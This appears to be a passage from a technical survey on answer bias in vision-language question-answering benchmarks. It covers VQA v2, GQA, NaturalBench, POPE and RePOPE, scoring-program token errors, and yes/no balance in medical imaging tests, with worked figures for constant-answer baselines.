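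| System | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained on half of v2, tested on v2 | Trained on all of v2, tested on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 | 24.04 |
| Two-layer LSTM, question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| Two-layer LSTM with image | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
| Co-attention model | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
| 2016 challenge winner (MCB) | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |

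After training on the old data, MCB scored 6.1 points lower on the new test than on the old one. Its accuracy fell from 81.20% to 70.40% on yes/no questions, but only by about 3 points on each of the other two question types. Since yes/no questions make up about 38% of the validation data, they account for roughly two thirds of the overall drop.

The change in answer frequencies is enough to explain the losses of the models with images. They lost between 6.1 and 6.8 points, and the question-only model, which was given no photographs, lost 6.8. Some of the loss in the models with images could still come from the new photographs being harder to tell apart.

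Training on the balanced data recovered much of the accuracy. MCB gained about 2 points with the smaller training set and another 3 with the full one, ending 1.2 points below its old score. The blind model recovered far less, so the image made a bigger difference. It added 8.6 points to the two-layer LSTM's score on VQA v2, compared with 6.2 on VQA v1.

Balancing also made it easier to tell good models from mediocre ones. In the 2016 VQA Challenge, the four best systems differed by at most 0.15 points on yes/no questions and by up to 7.03 points on "other" questions. MCB beat the co-attention model on yes/no questions by 1.2 points when both used VQA v1, and by 5.6 points when both used VQA v2.

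The results on pairs are less encouraging. After training on the old data, the co-attention model answered both questions correctly in 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 59.9%. After training on the balanced data, these figures were 17.7% and 49.4%.

After balanced training, the model gave different answers to the two photographs in 50.6% of pairs, up from 40.1%. But it was hardly more accurate on those pairs. It got at most 34% of them right before balanced training and 35% after, assuming that every pair it got right had two different answers. Balanced training mostly made the model repeat its answer less often, and did much less to improve its vision.

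### Why the skew survived

For 22% of the questions, workers reported that none of the 24 photographs was suitable. Often the object the question was about was so small that similar-looking photographs did not contain it. In other cases the required answer was too rare, such as a color other than yellow for a banana. Goyal and colleagues think that letting workers scroll through more photographs would have helped somewhat, but at a much higher cost.

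Even when a worker found a photograph, the ten new annotators sometimes gave the original answer again. This happened for about 9% of questions, because either people disagreed or the worker had made a mistake. If the 9% refers to pairs, only about 71% of the original questions (0.78 × 0.91) have a second photograph with a different answer.

Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, also put the share of questions that the method does not cover at 29%, and argue that biases therefore remain even among yes/no questions. The blind model's test-set score supports this. It scored 67.01% on yes/no questions, 5.8 points more than always answering "yes", so it could still predict some answers from the wording.

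Pairing also leaves the share of yes/no questions almost unchanged, which is the main reason constant "yes" lost so little.

For open questions, the new photograph's answer must differ from the original's but can still be a common one. Suppose the answers to a colour question are "white" 60% of the time, "black" 30% and "red" 10%, and workers find the other two colours in proportion to how common they are. They will usually pair a white object with a black one, and a red object with a white one. Adding the new photographs changes the shares to about 46%, 39% and 15%. With only two possible answers, the same procedure turns even a 98/2 split into 50/50.

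Goyal and colleagues' data show this kind of partial levelling. After balancing, "baseball" became slightly more common than "tennis" as the answer to "What sport" questions. The two dominated less than before, and skiing, surfing, frisbee and other sports had larger shares.

### GQA trims the common answers

Hudson and Manning balanced open questions as well, by discarding questions instead of adding photographs. They started with scene graphs, which list the objects in an image with their properties and relations. A program used these to generate over 22 million questions about 113,018 images. Because the program had composed each question, Hudson and Manning knew exactly what it was about.

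It grouped the questions at two levels, first by the kind of answer (such as colour) and then by subject as well (such as the colour of apples). Within each group, it went through the answers from most to least common. At each step, it discarded questions at random until those with the answers covered so far outnumbered the rest by no more than a fixed ratio.

For example, suppose 80 questions about apples have the answer "red", 12 "green" and 8 "yellow", and the ratio is 2. At the first step, "red" has 80 questions against 20 for the rest, so the program discards 40 of the "red" questions. It then treats "red" and "green" together as the common answers and compares them with "yellow". Further limits on the ratio between neighbouring answers preserve their order, so "red" remains the most common answer.

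The smoothing raised the entropy of the answers by 72%. After Hudson and Manning had also removed near-duplicates and adjusted the mix of question types, 1.7 million questions were left. These are some of the scores on the test set:

| System | Overall | Simple yes/no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per broad group | 28.93 | 53.40 | 16.52 |
| Most common answer per narrow group | 31.31 | 58.80 | 16.99 |
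| LSTM, question only | 41.07 | 65.78 | 22.69 |
| LSTM with image | 46.55 | 67.00 | 31.80 |
| MAC | 54.06 | 75.45 | 38.91 |
| People | 89.3 | 90.1 | 87.4 |

(MAC is a network that answers in several reasoning steps.)

The blind LSTM did worse on open questions than its counterpart on VQA v2, which scored 27.37% on "other" questions, though the two sets of questions are too different to compare closely. On simple yes/no questions, the blind LSTM still scored almost 16 percentage points above the 50% expected from random guessing, and adding the image raised its score by only 1.2 points.

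Part of the blind score comes from the decision to keep the most common answers ranked first. The rest probably comes from clues that the groups do not capture. Hudson and Manning found that MAC was more accurate on questions with more words, and suggested that longer questions may reveal more about the answer.

*ReasonVQA* (2025) uses a similar method for questions that require outside knowledge, but first reduces each group to its ten most frequent answers. This makes the distribution more even partly by removing rare answers, so a test built this way cannot measure how well a model handles questions that have them.

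Smoothing the test data also does not stop a model from favouring certain answers. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) and *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) still find such habits. The second paper compares a model's direct answers to GQA questions with answers that a fixed rule extracts from the model's own description of the image. For Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, two open VLMs, average accuracy on 957 questions was 77.8% with direct answers and 84.4% with descriptions. The models evidently extracted more information from the images than their direct answers reflected, though writing a description may help for reasons unrelated to bias.

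### NaturalBench balances every question and every image

NaturalBench balances answers more strictly than VQA v2 and GQA. Each test item has two photographs and two questions. If the answer to the first question is "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other, the answers to the second question are reversed. Both answers are therefore equally common for every question and every photograph.

NaturalBench is built from photographs that already had captions. It uses pairs whose captions were mixed up by CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that match images with text. ChatGPT used both captions to write questions with opposite answers for the two photographs. Two people checked each answer against the photograph, and a question stayed only if they agreed. This took about 500 hours of paid work at $14 an hour, or roughly $7,000. By contrast, VQA v2 required workers to look through up to 24 photographs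 for each of more than 600,000 questions.

The main English set has 7,600 photograph-question pairs in 1,900 groups of four. About three quarters of the questions are yes/no, and the rest offer two options, A and B. A model gets credit for a group only if all four answers are right.

Always giving the same answer is right half the time on single questions but never gets a whole group right. The NaturalBench paper also reports that GPT-3.5, trained without images on the questions and answers from half of the benchmark, did no better than random guessing on the other half.

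The last column of the table below is calculated from the first and shows how many groups a system would complete if its errors were independent.

| System | Single questions | Complete groups | Complete groups if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 50.0 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| BLIP-2 (smaller version) | 56.2 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 67.3 | 12.7 | 20.5 |
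| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| People | 97.5 | 92.1 | 90.4 |

BLIP-2 did better than chance on single questions but worse than chance on groups. This happens when a model often gives the same answer for both photographs, because at least one of those answers must be wrong. LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o also completed fewer groups than they would have if their errors were independent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, this gap is almost zero.

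These two models may still have a preferred answer. Some groups are easier than others, which raises the share of complete groups and could hide a small bias. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may well be closer to the human score.

To estimate how much a model's preference for one answer lowers its score, NaturalBench adjusts the threshold at which the model switches from one answer to the other. It sets the threshold separately for each group so that the model gives each answer exactly twice. With this adjustment, GPT-4o completed 75.6% of the groups instead of 40.5%, and LLaVA-1.5 13B completed 49.7% instead of 14.4%.

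These gains overstate what a fairer model could achieve. The adjustment uses the fact that each answer is correct twice, which isn't available to a model that answers one question at a time. This also leaves only six ways to answer the four questions, so random guessing would get all four right in 16.7% of groups instead of 6.3%. LLaVA-1.5's 49.7% is still far above that, so the model had often ranked the four questions correctly but given wrong answers.

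*Believing Is Seeing* tested three LLaVA models on NaturalBench's yes/no questions without the photographs. Each question comes with two photographs that have opposite answers, so one of them always contradicts the answer a model gives without seeing them. When the models could see the photographs, they were 22 to 37 points less accurate on the contradicting one than on the other. Their answers without photographs were mostly a default "yes" or "no" and did not reflect knowledge about the objects.

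NaturalBench's format is still in use. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tests on all 1,900 groups how repeating the prompt affects results, and *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) applies the same pairing to another benchmark.

Researchers can also balance a model's training data. In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA and Qwen models on 30,000 pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect. They made "yes" and "no" equally common among the binary questions because the source instruction data were mostly affirmative. The trained models answered "yes" less often, but the equal split may not be the only cause, since the training also taught them to reject responses with small, deliberate errors.

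### Does balancing remove real knowledge?

Balancing can also remove real-world differences in frequency. Training data with equally many yellow, green and brown bananas would wrongly teach a system that the three colours are equally common. Hudson and Manning accept this. They call an educated guess "a legitimate choice" when there is no other information, so they kept GQA's answers in their original order of frequency. They also think VQA-CP, whose answer frequencies deliberately differ between training and test, may penalise models unfairly.

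In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training on balanced data instead of the original data lowered their best model's score on the original test from 79.20% to 72.80%, but raised its score on the balanced test from 68.08% to 74.65%. The loss and the gain are almost equal, so the better choice of training data depends on which test is more like the questions the system will get in use.

Answer frequencies in a dataset often don't match how common things are in the world. In the clip-art data, answering "no" to every question that begins "Are there leaves on" scores 98.18%. Many more of the scenes contain trees full of leaves, but people asked about leaves only when the trees were bare. The answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no" because the clip-art library had no rain. A model that learns these frequencies is learning how the questions were produced, and would be wrong about most trees.

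The objection therefore holds for bananas but not for leaves, and VQA v2's method happens to partly separate the two cases. Workers could add a counterexample only if there was one among the 24 most similar COCO photographs. When a regularity had almost no exceptions, they usually found none, and the question kept its original answer. NaturalBench does not exempt such regularities. But because it is a test, it leaves what a model has learned elsewhere intact and only denies credit for answers that rely on that knowledge alone.

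Schwartz and Stanovsky raise a different objection in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), which is about language models. They argue that more powerful models exploit smaller correlations, so removing the obvious ones does not solve the problem. This applies to GQA, where the blind LSTM still used clues that remained after the smoothing. It applies less to exact pairs, because even a very subtle clue in the question cannot distinguish the two photographs, though patterns in the photographs can still mislead a model.

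Another option is to leave the answer frequencies unchanged and report accuracy on common and rare answers separately, as Kervadec and colleagues did with GQA-OOD. Even though they started from the smoothed version of GQA, 33,882 of their 51,045 validation questions had common answers and 17,163 had rare ones. A single average would therefore give the common answers almost twice as much weight as the rare ones.

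## What does a constant "yes" score on today's yes/no tests?

On POPE, a standard yes/no test for vision-language models (VLMs), a program that always answers "yes" is right exactly half the time, but its F1 score, POPE's main metric, is 0.667. On a 2026 radiology test, the same program is right about 72% of the time when asked whether a scan is abnormal. That beats 11 of the 12 models the test's creators tried.

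### How POPE chooses its questions

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to measure object hallucination, or reporting objects that are not in the picture. In POPE, the model answers yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" An existing method looked for hallucinated objects in the captions a model wrote, but its results depended on the wording of the instructions and favoured short captions.

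The most common version uses 500 photographs from COCO's validation set. COCO's labels cover 80 kinds of object, so a program can write the questions without further human work. For each photograph, it asks about three objects that are present and three that are absent. There are three ways of choosing the absent ones:

- random: any three objects that are not in the photograph
- popular: the three absent objects that are most frequent in the dataset
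- adversarial: the three absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph, such as skis for a picture of a snowboard.

Each method produces a test of 3,000 questions, half with the answer "yes" and half "no". The 1,500 "yes" questions are the same in all three tests. A constant "yes" therefore scores the same on each, however plausible the absent objects are.

Like Kafle and Kanan's TDIUC, POPE avoids people's habit of asking only about what they can see. It is also easy to extend. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version that adds photographs from two other datasets, GQA and A-OKVQA, for a total of 27,000 questions.

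### Why "yes" gets an F1 of 0.667

POPE reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1, with "yes" as the positive answer. Let TP (true positives) be the number of present objects to which the model says "yes", FP (false positives) the number of absent objects to which it says "yes", and FN (false negatives) the number of present objects to which it says "no". Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

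F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects it finds. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

A program that always answers "yes" has 1,500 true positives, 1,500 false positives and no false negatives. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 3,000 / 4,500 = 0.667. A program that always answers "no" has no true positives, so its F1 is 0, although both programs are right half the time.

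The scores differ because the formula leaves out correct "no" answers. If POPE treated "no" as the positive answer, the two programs would swap scores.

More generally, if a share p of the questions has the answer "yes", a constant "yes" has precision p and recall 1, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A program that ignores the image and says "yes" with probability q has precision p and recall q, so its F1 is 2pq / (p + q). On POPE, tossing a coin (q = 0.5) gives an F1 of 0.5. F1 rises with q, so a program that cannot see the image scores highest by always saying "yes".

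Even among models that use the image, F1 can favour those that lean towards "yes". Suppose two models each answer 80% of the 3,000 questions correctly. One finds every present object but reports 600 absent ones, which gives an F1 of 3,000 / 3,600 = 0.833. The other never reports an absent object but misses 600 present ones, which gives an F1 of 1,800 / 2,400 = 0.75.

*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) shows a milder case among the 17 open models it tested. Averaged over the three tests, InternVL2.5-26B had the highest F1, at 90.1%, just ahead of Ovis2-8B at 90.0%. But Ovis2-8B was more accurate, with 90.5% of its answers correct against 89.5%. Ovis2-8B answered "yes" to 45.5% of the questions, and InternVL2.5-26B to 54.0%.

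A constant answer scores differently when a test departs from POPE's even split. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE alongside 9,000 similar questions about photographs from Pascal VOC, another collection with object labels. Each of these photographs has one question about a present object and three about absent ones, so always answering "yes" gets 25% accuracy and an F1 of 0.4, while always answering "no" gets 75% accuracy but still an F1 of 0.

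### Errors in POPE's labels

POPE takes its answer key from COCO's object labels, some of which are wrong. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) corrected some of these errors in a version called POPE-R. For example, COCO labeled a plate as a "bowl" and a computer monitor as a "TV". POPE-R also leaves out questions that people cannot settle, such as whether a table with a bag on it is a dining table.

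Neuhaus and Hein checked all 500 photographs. Two people agreed on a new label for each question, "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

| Original answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (the same in all three tests) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels involve a similar or related object, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels mostly involve objects that are hard to see, such as a person behind glass or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. One of the ambiguous cases is whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

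Many more "yes" labels than "no" labels were wrong, so the original answer key favoured models that readily say "yes". A model earned a point for calling the scooter a motorcycle and lost one for not doing so.

RePOPE, the corrected version, drops the ambiguous questions and reverses the wrong labels. InternVL2.5-26B missed 98 of the 1,500 objects labeled present in the original, but only 12 of about 1,180 in the corrected version. It still fell from first place to tenth in average F1, because models that say "yes" less often gained even more. InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth place to second, and PaliGemma2-3B from fourteenth to fourth. Only 4.4 points separated the first and last of the 17 models on the original labels, so small changes could move a model many places.

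The random test also had very little room left to measure hallucination. Correcting the answer key roughly doubled the number of absent objects that most models wrongly reported, from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B and from 24 to 49 for Ovis2-4B. Mistakes in the key had hidden about half of these errors.

The correction also unbalanced the two answers. Going by the published counts, the three tests now average about 1,180 "yes" questions and 1,549 "no" questions, so "yes" is correct 43.2% of the time. A constant "yes" now has an F1 of about 0.60 instead of 0.667, and a constant "no" is right on 56.8% of the questions. Neuhaus and Hein therefore warn that accuracy on RePOPE needs careful interpretation.

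### How a program reads off the answer

Even with a correct answer key, a scoring program can misread the model's answer. A VLM scores every token in its vocabulary and, in the simplest setting, writes the one with the highest score. Some evaluation programs search the model's text for "yes" or "no". Others instead compare the scores of a "yes" token and a "no" token.

LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that many studies use, has four tokens for "yes" and four for "no", which differ in whether the word is capitalised and whether a space precedes it. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined what happens when a program compares the wrong pair. They ran LLaVA-1.5 on all 9,000 questions of POPE's COCO version, and every answer began with the capitalised form that includes a space. A program that compares the lower-case forms without a space is therefore using two tokens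 that the model never produced.

The next table compares this two-token method with one that considers all eight forms and so recovers what the model really answered.

| Test | Method | Yes rate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Two tokens | 0.760 | 0.631 | 0.959 | 0.761 |
| Adversarial | Eight tokens | 0.452 | 0.866 | 0.783 | 0.822 |
| Popular | Two tokens | 0.707 | 0.680 | 0.961 | 0.796 |
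| Popular | Eight tokens | 0.434 | 0.914 | 0.794 | 0.850 |
| Random | Two tokens | 0.644 | 0.746 | 0.961 | 0.840 |
| Random | Eight tokens | 0.411 | 0.965 | 0.794 | 0.871 |

LLaVA-1.5's answers were identical under both methods. On the adversarial test it answered "no" 1,644 times, but the two-token method counted 924 of these answers as "yes". The method never counted a "yes" as a "no". Someone who saw only the two-token results would conclude that LLaVA-1.5 has a strong yes-bias, although the model said "yes" to fewer than half the questions.

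F1 understates this error. Calculated from Jayakumar and Thilak's counts, accuracy on the adversarial test falls from 83.1% to 69.9%, more than twice the drop in F1. Of the 924 misread answers, 264 were about objects that were present, so misreading them as "yes" raised recall, which partly offset the lost precision in F1.

Jayakumar and Thilak then applied the same two token numbers to models with other vocabularies, where those numbers stand for unrelated pieces of text. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral scored 0.6667 on all three tests, and Qwen2-VL scored between 0.6667 and 0.6674. Both scored like a constant "yes" because comparing two irrelevant tokens gives the same result nearly every time. With LLaVA-1.5's eight token numbers, both models scored 0, like a constant "no". With the right tokens for each vocabulary, they scored between 0.85 and 0.92.

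Searching the written text can also fail. For a fifth model, InstructBLIP, the text the program searched did not begin with the answer, so the program found the wrong words and again produced an F1 of 0.6667 on every test. The model's true scores were between 0.82 and 0.88. An F1 of almost exactly 0.667 on all three tests is therefore a reason to check the scoring program before blaming the model.

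It is unclear how many published results contain such errors. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that report LLaVA-1.5's F1 on the adversarial test before and after a proposed improvement. The starting scores ranged from 73.5 to 82.1, and none of the papers described how the answers were read off. In five of the six, the reported improvement was smaller than the 6.1-point difference that the choice of tokens alone can make. The starting scores may also differ for other reasons, such as the prompt or the model's numerical precision, and Jayakumar and Thilak do not conclude that any of the improvements is false.

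### Do models still lean towards "yes"?

The tendency to answer "yes" to questions about absent objects predates VLMs. Kafle and Kanan found it when they tested the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge. Wadhawan and colleagues list the original POPE paper among the studies that found the same tendency in VLMs. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that every model scored below 10% on questions whose correct answer is a negative.

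In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) measured LLaVA-1.5's yes rate on six tests made of paired questions. The two questions in a pair are almost the same, or concern almost the same image, but have opposite answers. BEAF uses photographs with an object digitally removed. SugarCrepe and Winoground ask whether a caption fits an image, and in Winoground the right and wrong captions differ only in word order.

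| Test | "Yes" is correct | Model says "yes" | Accuracy | Both answers in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34.1% | 44.7% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% | 45.6% | 9.8% |
| MME | 50.0% | 42.3% | 79.0% | 30.8% |
| NaturalBench | 50.0% | 85.7% | 60.2% | 21.6% |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0% | 92.0% | 57.5% | 15.2% |
| Winoground | 50.0% | 95.4% | 53.4% | 7.4% |

On Winoground, these figures imply that the model said "yes" to 98.8% of matching captions and 92.0% of mismatched ones. On HallusionBench, always answering "no" would score 57.8%, 12 points more than the model scored.

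The same model answered "yes" too rarely on MME, where many questions ask about famous landmarks, films or artworks. On POPE, its yes rate was 49.7% with random absent objects, 52.1% with popular ones and 57.9% with adversarial ones. Its bias towards "yes" therefore depends on the test and is strongest when the absent object would plausibly appear in the picture.

It also depends on the setup. On the adversarial test, Chan and colleagues found 57.9% and Jayakumar and Thilak found 45.2% for the same model, although the two teams measured nearly the same accuracy (82.2% and 83.1%). Jayakumar and Thilak ran a compressed copy of the model that stores each weight in 4 bits, which may explain part of the difference. The prompts may also have differed.

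LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and Neuhaus and Hein's study covers somewhat newer models. Whether these models say "yes" too often or too rarely depends on the labels. Twelve of the 17 said it too rarely by the original labels, but 11 said it too often by the corrected ones, under which "yes" is the right answer to only 43.2% of the questions. Most were within a few percentage points of that share, but InternVL2.5-26B-MPO answered "yes" to 54.9% of the questions.

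Newer models, like older ones, lean more strongly toward "yes" on harder questions. Wadhawan and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and the older LLaVA-1.5 all preferred "yes" on NaturalBench, even when the correct answer was "no".

### Skewed training data or misplaced attention?

Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the yes-bias to training data. VLMs learn to follow instructions about images from example instructions paired with good responses. LLaVA-1.5 used about 665,000 such examples, and the answer to most of its yes/no questions is "yes". A model trained on such data can learn a prior in favour of "yes", as earlier VQA models did from VQA v1.

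Their own experiment, which trained models on evenly split pairs of correct and incorrect responses, only partly supports this. After the training, some models answered "no" more often than "yes" on NaturalBench, most clearly the larger LLaVA model. An even split alone is unlikely to produce a preference for "no".

Wadhawan and colleagues also trained the models on the correct responses alone. The share of NaturalBench groups completed fell from 12.7% to 12.2% for LLaVA-1.5 7B and from 30.8% to 23.7% for Qwen2-VL 7B. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect responses raised the shares from the original levels to 14.5% and 32.5%. Balanced examples on their own did not help these models tell the images apart, though Wadhawan and colleagues suggest that the losses may be due to overfitting on a small dataset, and the scores do not measure the yes rate directly.

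Chan and colleagues look for the cause inside the model. At each layer, a VLM assigns weights, known as attention, that determine how much each part of its input contributes to the answer. The input consists of a system part, which holds a start marker and general instructions, followed by the image and the question. Earlier studies found that the system part often receives over 70% of the attention, although it contains almost no useful information about the question.

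To test whether this matters, Chan and colleagues removed all attention to the system part in the last 8 of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers. They split the freed attention between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had.

| Test | Yes rate before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 89.8 → 59.6 | 45.6 → 53.3 |
| NaturalBench | 85.7 → 66.7 | 60.2 → 66.0 |
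| Winoground | 95.4 → 75.4 | 53.4 → 57.9 |
| POPE, adversarial | 57.9 → 45.5 | 82.2 → 85.1 |
| POPE, random | 49.7 → 42.0 | 90.4 → 88.7 |
| MME | 42.3 → 29.0 | 79.0 → 72.8 |

Removing the system attention without giving it to the image or the question made little difference. On HallusionBench, accuracy was 58.0% when all of the freed attention went to the question and 51.5% when it went to the image. This is at odds with the common theory that VLMs hallucinate because they pay too little attention to the image.

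Chan and colleagues think that too much system attention makes the model rely on a rough overall impression of its input. This impression is enough to recognise a landmark but not to notice a missing object, and when it does not determine the answer, the model defaults to "yes". As evidence, they found that the model's internal representations of the image and the text became less alike after the change, as one would expect if the model was blending them less.

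The change lowered the yes rate on every test. Accuracy rose where the model had been saying "yes" far too often, and fell where it had not. Anything that made the model less likely to say "yes" might have produced much the same pattern without improving its vision. Even the best result on HallusionBench, 58.0%, is only 0.2 points above the 57.8% for always answering "no".

The two explanations are compatible, since Chan and colleagues assume that the model learned its attention pattern in training. Neither has much support yet beyond the LLaVA and Qwen families. Models can also favour one answer when there is no image. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten recent language models written moral dilemmas and found that some, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, strongly favoured the word "no".

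### Medical tests with even and uneven answers

Some medical datasets deliberately balance the two answers. *PATHVQA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of 32,799 questions about pathology images, of which 16,334 are yes/no questions. The answer is "yes" to 8,145 of these and "no" to 8,189, so a constant "yes" is right on 49.9% of the yes/no questions and 24.8% of the whole dataset.

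A program wrote the questions from the images' captions. It turned a statement such as "microscopy shows coagulative necrosis" into a question with the answer "yes". To make a question with the answer "no", it replaced the key phrase with one of the same grammatical type from another caption. The new phrase may fit badly with the rest of the question, which could reveal the answer without the image.

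Some medical VQA tests do not have an even split of "yes" and "no" answers. Byun and colleagues pooled questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019 to avoid imbalances specific to one dataset, but pooling alone does not make "yes" and "no" equally common. Readers also need to know how often "yes" is correct to judge a model's accuracy on yes/no questions from these datasets.

An uneven split between "yes" and "no" answers can cause a test to overrate weak models and underrate good ones. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière et al., 2026) tested 12 VLMs on 9,000 questions about 1,000 CT and MRI images. One question per image asks whether the image is abnormal, using one of four wordings, such as "Is this image abnormal?" and "Does this scan reveal any abnormalities?", and "yes" means abnormal in all four. Since 71.9% of the images are abnormal, always answering "yes" gives 71.9% accuracy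 and always answering "no" gives 28.1%. If the test used F1 instead, always answering "yes" would score 0.84.

Other questions ask about a particular disease or injury, for example "Is there evidence of a liver lesion in this image?" Butsanets and colleagues report one score for questions about pathologies that are present, where "yes" is correct, and another for questions about pathologies that are absent, where "no" is correct. The last column below averages the two scores, so any constant answer gets 50%.

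| Model | Abnormality | Pathology present | Pathology absent | Average of present and absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant "yes" | 71.9 | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Constant "no" | 28.1 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 74.4 | 86.7 | 33.7 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.5 | 78.1 | 21.4 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5 | 69.2 | 47.4 | 58.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 60.6 | 65.5 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.9 | 85.9 | 27.8 | 56.9 |
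| MedGemma-4B | 55.4 | 54.2 | 77.4 | 65.8 |
| Lingshu-32B | 54.5 | 46.4 | 88.8 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 49.8 | 55.3 | 61.3 | 58.3 |
| Lingshu-7B | 47.9 | 57.0 | 78.8 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 54.9 | 68.3 | 61.6 |
| LLaVA-Med | 22.4 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.8 | 50.2 | 30.1 | 40.2 |

Only InternVL3.5-14B beat the constant "yes" on abnormality, by 2.5 points. It was also wrong on about two thirds of the questions about absent pathologies, so its abnormality score may reflect a tendency to answer "yes" as much as its ability to read the scans. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came second on abnormality, but its average on the pathology questions was no better than that of a constant answer.

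The four models with the highest averages (HuatuoGPT-Vision, both Lingshu models and MedGemma) are all medical models. They do better on questions whose answer is "no" than on those whose answer is "yes". This helps them little on abnormality, where 72% of the answers are "yes", and they scored between 47.9% and 60.6%.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than random guessing on the abnormality questions. Butsanets and colleagues suspect that safety training makes these models reluctant to call a scan abnormal, so they default to "no". That can't be the whole explanation, because always answering "no" would score 28.1%, and both models scored lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.8%, so it must have failed on at least 37% of the normal scans, for which "no" is correct.

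The scoring program looked for the expected word in each response, so it would have marked refusals and differently worded answers as wrong. This may also be why Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 40.2% on the pathology questions, where always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. Both models date from 2025, and their successors may do much better.

The wording of a question also affects how often a model answers "yes". When a pathology was absent, InternVL3.5-14B was right 48.4% of the time on "Are there signs of" questions, but only 18.5% of the time on questions asking whether a body part "is affected by" the pathology. (Butsanets and colleagues print 7.71% for "Is there evidence of", but only 47.71% fits the model's overall score, so a digit is probably missing.) Each wording came with different images, which may explain some of the variation.

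Changing the question format can reverse a model's bias. When asked directly about an absent pathology, MedGemma and Lingshu-7B usually answered "no" correctly. In multiple-choice questions, the same models seemed biased toward finding a pathology. As the share of questions offering "no pathology seen" as an option rose from none to all, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 50.2% and Lingshu-7B's from 59.2% to 49.1%. The two general-purpose models in this comparison were slightly more accurate with the option than without it.

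Butsanets and colleagues also trained three of the models on RadImageNet-VQA's own training data. Their scores on abnormality questions rose to between 85.9% and 87.7%, at least 14 points above a constant "yes". For Lingshu-7B, the training reversed the imbalance on pathology questions. Its accuracy rose from 57.0% to 84.3% when the pathology was present and fell from 78.8% to 65.3% when it was absent. The model improved overall, with the average of the two accuracies rising by about 7 points, but it also answered "yes" more often.

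## Can current models still score without the image?

Current models can still score on many tests without the image. In a 2026 audit, models given only the text correctly answered two thirds of a set of questions about science diagrams and just over half of a benchmark of college-level exam questions. But when people write yes/no questions that depend on the image, even strong recent models do little better than chance without it.

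### Where VQA v2 stands

VQA v2 is still used but no longer seems to be a main measure of progress. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (Joshi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a suite of 33 datasets and calls it a "legacy baseline". *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) audits 18 widely used vision-language benchmarks, and VQA v2 is not among them. It is unclear what today's strongest models would score on it, or how many developers still report a result.

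The closest recent figures come from Joshi and colleagues, who tested 27 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. They group VQA v2 with two newer tests, MMBench and MMMU-Pro, and the models scored between 65% and 80% on this group.

### Removing or replacing the image

The blind baselines in early VQA papers were separate models trained without images. Researchers now usually test a fully trained VLM without giving it the image.

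Testing a finished VLM without the image can underestimate how well the answer can be guessed from the question alone. Unlike a blind baseline, the VLM may not have learned the dataset's answer frequencies, and it may reply that it cannot see a picture, which counts as wrong.

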